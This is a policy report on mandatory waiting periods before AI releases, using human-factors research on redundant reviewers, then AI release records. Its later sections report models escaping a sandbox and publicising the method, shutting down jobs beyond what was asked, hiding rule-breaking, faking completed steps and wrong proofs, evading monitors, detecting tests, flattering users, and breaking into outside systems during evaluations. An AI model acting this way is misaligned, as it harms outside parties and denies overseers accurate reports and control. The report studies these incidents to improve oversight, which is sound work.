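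In practice the misses will be related. Two reviewers with similar training who read the same company summary will tend to overlook the same things. If q is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

q² + r × q × (1 − q).

With q at 0.5 and r at 0.4, both reviewers miss the flaw 35% of the time (0.25 + 0.10), so the pair finds it only 65% of the time.

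Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task, also reduces each reviewer's own chance of finding the flaw. A reviewer working alone finds it 50% of the time, and the table shows how far each member's chance can fall before a pair does no better than that.

| Two reviewers | Each finds the flaw | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, full effort | 50% | 75% |
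| Misses correlated at 0.4, full effort | 50% | 65% |
| Independent misses, reduced effort | 29% | 50% |
| Misses correlated at 0.4, reduced effort | 36% | 50% |

In the earlier model of review hours, a reviewer needs about 35 hours to reach a 50% chance of catching a flaw and about 17 hours to reach 29%. A second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's therefore adds nothing only if sharing the task makes both people halve their hours, but if their misses are correlated, cutting their hours by about a third is enough to cancel the benefit.

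*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied the security of nuclear facilities, that assumes each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under this assumption, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. As an invented example, suppose one person catches 90% of problems and each added person lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people together then catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

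A longer wait does nothing about correlated misses unless somebody uses the time to bring in a reviewer who knows different things.

### Checking less when someone else is checking

Cymek and colleagues measured loafing directly. In a simulated control room of a chemical plant, 36 people, nearly all students, did mental arithmetic, operated the valves of a cooling system, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reactors. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for these checks, while others were told that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

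| | Full checks out of 144 | Share of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Each person in a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| Both members of a pair together | 125.0 | 87% |

People in pairs checked about a quarter less than people working alone. The pair's combined total was higher than one person's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person.

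The experiment's own figures support a milder conclusion. Two people who each independently checked 78% of the diagnoses would together have covered about 95%. The real pairs covered 87%, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the possible gain from adding a second person. With only 36 participants, the experiment is too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Pairs checked more than people working alone, and their lead was largest at the start. As the 48 minutes passed, people working alone came to check slightly more and pairs slightly less. This suggests that a group's early diligence is a poor guide to its later behavior, though it would be rash to extend the trend to two weeks.

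The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not whether they missed faults. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), people who thought they had a partner also made fewer checks, and they were more likely to miss a failure of the automation. Neither experiment could show whether a pair was better than one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything.

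Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for people to find and compared teams of two with individuals. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

A 25% drop in each person's detection rate matters less when flaws are hard to find. If misses are independent, the drop cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone would find about 89% of the failures. If that person would find only 50%, each partner finds 37.5% and the pair finds 61%. Results from fairly easy monitoring tasks may therefore understate the value of a second safety reviewer, although correlated misses would reduce that value.

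Cymek also found that when pairs expected individual feedback on their performance after the experiment, their members checked about as much as people working alone, and the advantage of having two people reappeared. The 2013 experiment likewise found less loafing when people expected such feedback.

Safety reviewers rarely get feedback on what they missed, because a flaw may stay hidden for months or forever. A company could still provide some by recording what each reviewer found and mixing in practice reports with planted faults. Having reviewers sign one joint recommendation makes such feedback harder to give, since it hides who read what.

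### Crews with a busy second member

Studies of simulated flight produced similar results. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. A computer aid told them when to respond to events on their instruments, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges and map were always right.

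On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. However, the second member also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the first could press the response buttons, so the experiment tested a distracted assistant rather than a second full-time monitor. A senior executive who joins a safety review while running a department is in a fairly similar position. Cymek and colleagues report that a later study by Mosier and others also found no clear advantage for teams.

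Skitka had more success with training. Participants who learned about the specific mistakes people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling participants they had to verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Training about specific mistakes did not reduce the number of unannounced events participants missed. This suggests that teaching safety reviewers how evaluation reports typically mislead could help, though probably less with problems that a report leaves out.

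People often suggest making somebody accountable, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline-type pilots feel more accountable in simulated flights, with no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that assigning responsibility makes people careful. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a backup checker can strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the arrangement. The expectation of individual feedback in Cymek's experiments may have worked better because it was more concrete than a general statement of responsibility.

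### Reading after someone else has checked

In a release review, the review body checks the model after the company's testers. *Lean back or lean in?*, an experiment with circuit boards, shows what may go wrong when someone checks second.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so searching the picture was part of the task. Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, marking any defects it found. The robot's marks were right for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

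Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and those following the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about the same area, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students following the robot were looking without really paying attention.

If that is right, time sheets can't reveal loafing, because two reviewers could each record 20 hours while one of them did much less thinking. But the evidence is not strong. The published result is significant on a one-sided test, but the same test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the more usual two-sided test. The robot's marks might also have drawn the students' attention away from unmarked defects, which would be a different problem from reduced effort.

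The same article describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone. A reliable testing team could have the same effect on a review body. After several releases in which the testers' reports held up, reviewers might start to feel that reading them closely is a waste of time. A longer wait gives them more time to read the reports but does not make close reading seem more worthwhile.

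### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, especially for high-risk drugs. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares the answer and asks the second to confirm it.

Evidence that double-checking reduces errors is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. Only one high-quality study found fewer errors with a double-check, and none showed less harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the review mainly showed a shortage of good research. The Institute still recommends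 independent checks if hospitals use them selectively.

An older comparison did find a benefit from double-checking. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is about one fewer error per 1,160 medicines, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered much in practice.

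A large observational study helps explain these weak results. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses usually carried out the double-checks that hospital rules required, but they almost always used primed checks. These were no better than a single nurse's check at preventing errors or making them less serious, and each took 6.4 minutes. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reports that compliance was over 90% but only about 1% of checks were fully independent.

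Nurses had understandable reasons for using primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that staff were short of people and time. Some nurses also saw no point in a full second check of a familiar drug for a familiar patient. One asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had not changed in three shifts. The researchers described the primed checks as "performative at best".

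In a release review, a primed check might start with a colleague who has read the evaluation report telling the second reviewer that it looks fine apart from one odd cybersecurity score. The second reviewer then looks at little else. This would count as a second review, but it would barely change the chance of finding a different flaw. Giving the same two people two more weeks would help only if they stopped working this way.

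The one encouraging result in the hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues was that errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. The extra check may not explain the whole difference, because nurses may have asked for help when something looked wrong, or more careful nurses may have asked more often. But the finding is consistent with reviewers making better use of a second look when they have a reason for it. That favours letting any reviewer call for more time over imposing the same extra time on every release.

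*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested independence more directly. In the study, 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains over 32 minutes. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Everyone had a partner, so the study doesn't show how much either method improves on one person checking alone. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, and safety review is mostly analysis.

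### A pause for a whole surgical team

The closest field example of a pause imposed on a group comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires the whole team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, the time-out, team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and mention anything they are worried about.

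Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements over the same months could explain part of the fall. The checklist also prompted staff to give antibiotics on time and count sponges, so its effect can't be credited to the pause alone.

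*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reports a much larger test, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
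| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for deaths was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are compatible with a worthwhile reduction or with none. They are much less compatible with a near-halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial called *The Checklist Conundrum* that many Ontario teams had probably not used the checklist properly. Hospitals had to report their compliance publicly and reported very high rates, but a team can tick the form without stopping to talk. He also thought three months was too short for staff to learn a new way of working. The hospital studies of double-checking make improper use a plausible explanation, since nurses there also complied with a rule while leaving out the part meant to make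 it work.

Still, anyone can defend a failed procedure by saying that people did it badly. If a rule works only with training and enthusiasm that a province can't supply, the disappointing result better predicts what legislation would achieve. Ontario's hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, which may have left less to improve.

A record that 14 days passed between a safety evaluation and a release would show a regulator even less than Ontario's forms did. To learn whether a wait had worked, the regulator would need to know who read the evidence, what concerns they raised and what the company did in response. It should choose these measures before the rule takes effect. Otherwise, supporters could blame any poor result on bad implementation.

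### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Loafing reduces the number of flaws individuals find. A group can also fail because its members never combine the important facts they have found. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everybody knows favour one option but the full set favours another.

Suppose three reviewers must choose between launching a model now and holding it back for a repair. Three facts favour launching, and all three reviewers know them. Six facts favour a repair, but each reviewer knows only two. Everyone therefore arrives at the meeting with three reasons to launch and two to wait, and everyone leans toward launching. If they pooled what they knew, they would see six reasons to wait and three to launch. (The example treats all nine facts as equally important.)

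Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave four-person groups information about three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups did.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, with more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Members also talked far more about facts they all knew than about facts only one of them had.

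Part of the reason is probability. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know comes up in 66% of meetings and a fact only one of them knows comes up in 30%. If a longer meeting doubles each reviewer's chance to 60%, the figures rise to 94% and 60%. More discussion time can therefore help reviewers pool what they know, provided they don't spend it repeating what everyone already knows.

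Another difficulty is that reviewers arrive with a preference. A reviewer who favours launching may dismiss a worrying new fact as a minor exception. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned each other's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. A meeting that opens with a show of hands is therefore likely to waste what members learned separately.

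Release reviews probably have some features of a hidden profile, because a cybersecurity specialist, a biologist and an engineer each know things the others don't. But the experiments were designed to make the shared facts misleading, so the failure rate in the laboratory is not an estimate of how often review bodies get it wrong. In many real reviews, the facts that everyone knows will point to the right decision, and pooling the rest will confirm it.

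### Time pressure in groups

Two experiments that varied time pressure in group decisions are the closest laboratory evidence on whether a delay would help a review body.

Kelly and Karau (1999), in *Group Decision Making*, asked three-person groups to choose which of two fictional cholesterol drugs a company should market. They varied the time pressure and how strongly the members' initial information favored one drug. Groups mostly followed their initial preferences. Time pressure could make the decision better or worse, depending on how strong those preferences were and what the group discussed.

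This fits Karau and Kelly's earlier argument that time pressure makes a group concentrate on whatever seems most important for finishing the task. That focus does little harm, and may prevent distraction, when the obvious facts point to the right answer. But a hurried group will probably pass over a decisive fact that looks like a side issue, such as one strange transcript in an appendix.

*Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (Bowman and Wittenbaum, 2012) found that time pressure influenced both how the groups discussed their information and how well they decided.

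Both experiments studied short laboratory discussions in which the groups had nothing to do except talk about the problem. Neither tested a compulsory wait of several days. A 14-day wait before a one-hour meeting could leave the discussion just as hurried as before. If time pressure during discussion is the problem, the review body needs a longer meeting, or a second one, more than it needs extra days beforehand.

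The experiments also suggest that extra time would help most when reviewers begin with a mistaken preference and at least one of them has evidence against it. If they have all read the same summary and agree with it, more discussion will mostly repeat it, and the wait would be better spent getting new evidence.

### How a group could use the wait

These findings suggest a way to organise a waiting period. Each reviewer would first work alone, then the group would exchange evidence, and the company would answer any objections before the decision. No known experiment has tested the whole sequence.

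| Stage | Responsible person | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading, with written findings | Each reviewer, under their own name | Tested in part: independent checks and individual feedback |
| Exchange of evidence | A coordinator | Inferred from hidden-profile experiments |
| Written answers to objections | A named engineer or manager | Mostly inferred |
| Final discussion and decision | The usual decision-maker | Inferred from experiments on time pressure |

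In the first stage, each reviewer would write down the problems they found, the tests they still want and a provisional recommendation. They would do this before talking to colleagues and, if possible, before seeing the company's recommendation. The railway experiment supports having reviewers work separately, and Cymek's experiments support telling them that someone will look at their individual contributions. These experiments all used short tasks with clear right answers, so applying their results to a long technical review is an extrapolation.

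Having every reviewer read everything would waste scarce expertise. A biologist could review the biology tests and an engineer the safeguards, but then no one would check either reviewer's work. A reasonable compromise is to give each important section two reviewers who don't confer, and to choose people with different backgrounds so that they are less likely to miss the same problems.

The coordinator would then put all the findings into one list, marking those that only one reviewer reported. The group would discuss those first, because a group is most likely to neglect them. The recommendations would stay sealed until everyone had discussed the list, which keeps the benefit of an early independent judgement while preventing the first opinions from dominating the meeting.

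In the third stage, a named person at the company would reply in writing to each objection, with evidence, and the reviewer who raised it would say whether the reply was satisfactory. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups facing hidden profiles decided better when their members disagreed at the start, even if nobody initially favoured the best option. Their experiment supports taking disagreement seriously, but it did not test written replies. Requiring a reply also addresses the risk that a lone objector gives up during a long wait because nobody responds.

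Appointing someone to each stage should make it harder for reviewers to assume that a colleague is handling it. Judging by the pilots in the accountability experiment, naming someone on a form may change nothing, so the coordinator would have to check that each person had delivered something specific, such as a list of findings or a test result.

Suppose the separate reading takes five working days, as in the earlier examples. If the exchange took two more days and the replies three, the process would take ten working days, or 14 calendar days. The last two durations are guesses, and a small update might need half as long. A company could run the same process voluntarily, but a compulsory wait would add protection against a manager who wants to skip the replies to meet a launch date.

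## What the record of AI releases shows

AI companies have released models after a few days to several months of testing, and in 2026 they held several back. None of these delays was designed to test whether waiting improves review, but the companies have published enough about a few launches to show how reviewers used their time and how management responded to the findings.

### How long testers have had

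Testers had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Press reports in 2024 said they had about a week with its successor, GPT-4o. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's latest models had only days, sometimes less than a week. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some researchers at OpenAI also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models.

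One week is about 96% shorter than six months, but nobody has published how many hours testers worked in either period. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week in 2025 may have contained far more testing than a week in 2022. Automation helps less when experts have to probe a model by hand.

Testing a near-final model lets slow studies begin before the company has finished training. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), expert probing and trials with biology graduates took longer than automated tests, so the company ran them on an earlier version. Staff then compared the automated test scores of the earlier and final versions and judged that their dangerous abilities were similar. This approach gives reviewers evidence from slow studies without delaying the launch, but it could miss a change late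 in training that the automated tests don't measure.

Companies often name their outside testers without saying how long those testers had access to the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's November models before release, but gives no access times. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to the blog Tech Trenches. It was measuring how fast AI was improving there, not whether a particular model was ready to launch.

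The closest thing to a published figure for review hours comes from Anthropic, which says its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time". The assessment looked for unwanted goals and behaviour. The figure doesn't establish how long the assessment took, because six hundred hours, for example, could mean fifteen people working for a week or two people working for nearly two months. It also doesn't separate time spent running the tests from time spent judging the results.

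Running the same tests for longer may reveal little if the model detects that they are tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and another two weeks of the same scenarios would not show whether it does.

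### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release review in unusual detail.

OpenAI had put the update through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but no launch test measured sycophancy.

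Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

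The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public use exposed the fault within about three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many more people were using the update than had tried it in the small trial.

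A longer user trial might well have made the decision worse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Two more weeks could have given management more evidence that people liked the update, which was true but irrelevant to whether the model was too agreeable.

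Giving the expert testers more time looks more promising. They could have compared the new version with the old one on the same conversations to try to work out what felt wrong. They could also have checked it against the company's specification for model behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the specification had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. A few days might have been enough to identify a specific problem, if somebody had asked the testers to pursue their unease.

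Even so, management already had a warning and decided that other evidence outweighed it. A fixed wait would have changed that decision only if the extra days had produced more persuasive evidence. The warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight, because OpenAI has not said how often testers felt that a model was slightly off before a launch that went well. If testers say this about most updates, stopping every time would delay many harmless ones.

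OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned the reasons for stopping a launch. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. That could add time before release, but its main advantage is that volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-up rating.

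A waiting period limited to major releases would not have covered this update. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company later concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

### Four delays in 2026

The best-known delays of 2026 were nearly all conditional holds.

| Models | What began the delay | Known work during it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
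| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to find and exploit serious software flaws | Use by defenders, development of safeguards | Release of a newer model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Warning of possibly critical hacking ability | Tighter internal controls | Limited rollout with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Not published | No end known |
| Some newer Anthropic models | Safeguards that needed improvement | Work on filters against misuse | No end known |

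Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. Testers found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced that only selected partners would get the model, for defensive work, a restriction its safety policy did not require.

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 partner organisations received access and found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. An Anthropic manager said that testing and feedback in those months had shaped the later public release. The company also had hackers attack the new safeguards, and it told Semafor that none had got past them (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*).

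The wait for a general release ended on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, rather than Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that filters pass risky requests to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The delay thus produced new safeguards and gave defenders time to repair their software, but neither required a closer reading of the original evaluation. The delay also didn't keep everyone out, as an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

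OpenAI warned on 7 August that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level. It began a rollout to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, because it considered the restrictions sufficient. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. Without a published earlier launch date, it is impossible to tell how much of the 27 days was a delay.

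OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. By contrast, testers' doubts about GPT-4o did not stop its launch. The researchers may have had stronger evidence this time, and OpenAI had also just had a summer of embarrassing incidents. Nothing published suggests that a compulsory delay prompted the objections.

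The scope of Anthropic's later hold is less clear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Yet it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold, on some newer models, until Anthropic improves the filters that catch misuse. The company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This hold is easily confused with a separate delay in training Anthropic's next model, which included work such as the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects, described by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

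These cases can't show whether delay makes a release safer. There are only four, from two companies, and the companies supplied most of the dates. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run, and the same is true of most planned launches. No company released the same model both with and without a hold, so there is also no comparison group. Comparing held models with others would have the same problem as comparing slow drug reviews with fast ones, since companies tend to hold back the models that worry them most.

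The holds show that companies can delay a launch without a required minimum wait, at least when the danger is specific and management takes it seriously. A mandatory wait would matter more for releases like the GPT-4o update, which management did not see enough reason to stop.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic has used one fixed period that resembles a waiting period, but it came before internal use rather than public release. Staff introduced a 24-hour review before employees could use Mythos Preview, because its progress made them worry that a model with unwanted goals might damage Anthropic's systems from inside. Previously, the company let employees use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready.

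For those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could run it in internal tools that let it act with some independence, such as the coding program Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They included:

- a large automated search for bad behaviour, repeated on a variant in which researchers had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested
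- checks on whether the model could evade safeguards, or was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- a replay of a week of real requests from employees to coding agents
- attempts by security experts to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or important cryptographic keys.

The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. The 24-hour wait therefore had assigned reviewers, planned tests and a decision at the end, much like the waits for clinical trials and mergers. The replay covered a week of requests in at most a day, which shows how testers can gain more experience in a short period.

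The team found no evidence of consistent unwanted goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But the tests also showed worrying tendencies. The model was better than its predecessor at carrying out side tasks without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

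The review missed the most serious behaviour, which appeared only once employees were using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job and it shut down everyone else's similar jobs. Early versions also occasionally broke a rule and tried to hide it.

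According to Anthropic's analysis, the automated search did not imitate very long working sessions well, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a modest number of tests. Restricting access to a small group made the review safer, but the group's use was less varied than normal use. The time limit also encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures.

More days would have eased some of these problems. If a behaviour occurs in one ordinary session in a million, it has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 sessions and about a 63% chance in a million sessions. A review ten times as long could help a great deal, provided that testers kept generating sessions at the same rate and somebody noticed the bad one. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code found clear cover-ups in fewer than one session in a million, so the example may be optimistic for cover-ups.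 Testers can improve the odds by designing situations likely to elicit misbehaviour.

Anthropic discovered some oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which also suggests that more time could help. These oversights had put the company at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its written reasoning too much. But fourteen days of the same unrealistic tests with the same small group would have repeated most of the original weaknesses.

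Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical problems don't use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them inside the tools employees actually use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. The review is the closest real case to the waiting periods in this report, but it is a single case, and it did not stop or change the deployment that followed.

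### Incidents before release

Many of the worst incidents of 2026, including those with Mythos Preview, happened before the model involved was released to the public. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

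OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta blamed a similar break-in on an outside testing company, which had mistakenly left Meta's Muse model with internet access. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

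A wait between evaluation and public release would have started too late to prevent any of these incidents. It might have increased the danger if staff had used the extra days to run more tests in improperly sealed environments. Better isolation and live monitoring would address this problem more directly. A wait before internal use could also help, but only if the tests run during the wait are safe.

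The delay before anyone noticed also matters. If a company takes months to discover that its model broke into another firm's systems during a test, reviewers may approve the release without knowing about it. Checking the logs of finished tests would be a sensible use of a waiting period, and it doesn't require the model to have any further contact with the outside world.

### Who reviews, and how independently

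At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make the final judgement usually read others' conclusions first. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from staff reports. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a new model, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the model affects the company's published risk assessment.

Giving the decision to one named officer makes it clear who is responsible. But an officer who sees colleagues' comments along with the evidence may be swayed by them, much like a nurse who hears the dose before checking it. Neither company has said whether its reviewers record their own views before seeing anyone else's.

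The 24-hour review had some separation because different specialists ran different tests, but Anthropic doesn't say that two people judged the same evidence separately. Combining a dozen sets of results into one recommendation can also hide a concern that only one specialist had. If the research leaders saw only the combined version, they would have had little chance of noticing such a concern.

Independent judgement becomes more valuable as the evidence gets harder to score. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company could no longer use them to measure how dangerous it was. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and employees' impressions, both of which it considers uncertain. Two reviewers can easily interpret such evidence differently, and a company would learn from their disagreement if it recorded both opinions.

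Outside evaluators don't work for the company, but they still depend on it for access. Amodei proposed that they work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun such an arrangement. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have not given them everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts that outside tests constrain companies much, because a company can run them and then launch anyway. Tech Trenches points out that when METR reported on its eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other experts therefore could not check METR's conclusions.

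## Delays in current rules and proposals, and the objections to them

Companies mostly decide how much time and access outside reviewers get. The American measures of 2026 would do more to change who sees a model before release than to set a minimum time for examining it. The best-known proposal for a minimum, from Amodei, would delay a model's use in AI research, not its release.

| | Executive order | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Amodei's proposal | Anthropic's trial |
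|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Developer gives access | Commerce Secretary issues an order | Developer finishes a much more capable model | Training ends |
| How long it runs | Up to 30 days | 45 days, or 90 for a final order | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| What has to wait | Nothing | Whatever the order restricts | Use in research to build better models | The same use |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | Commerce Secretary | Government, under a separate principle | Anthropic only |
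| Effect of changing the model | No rule in the order | A repair can end the order early | New wait if the model is significantly more capable | New wait if the model advances the frontier |

### The federal access window

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, selects models by their hacking ability alone. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was unusually good at biology but average at hacking would not qualify.

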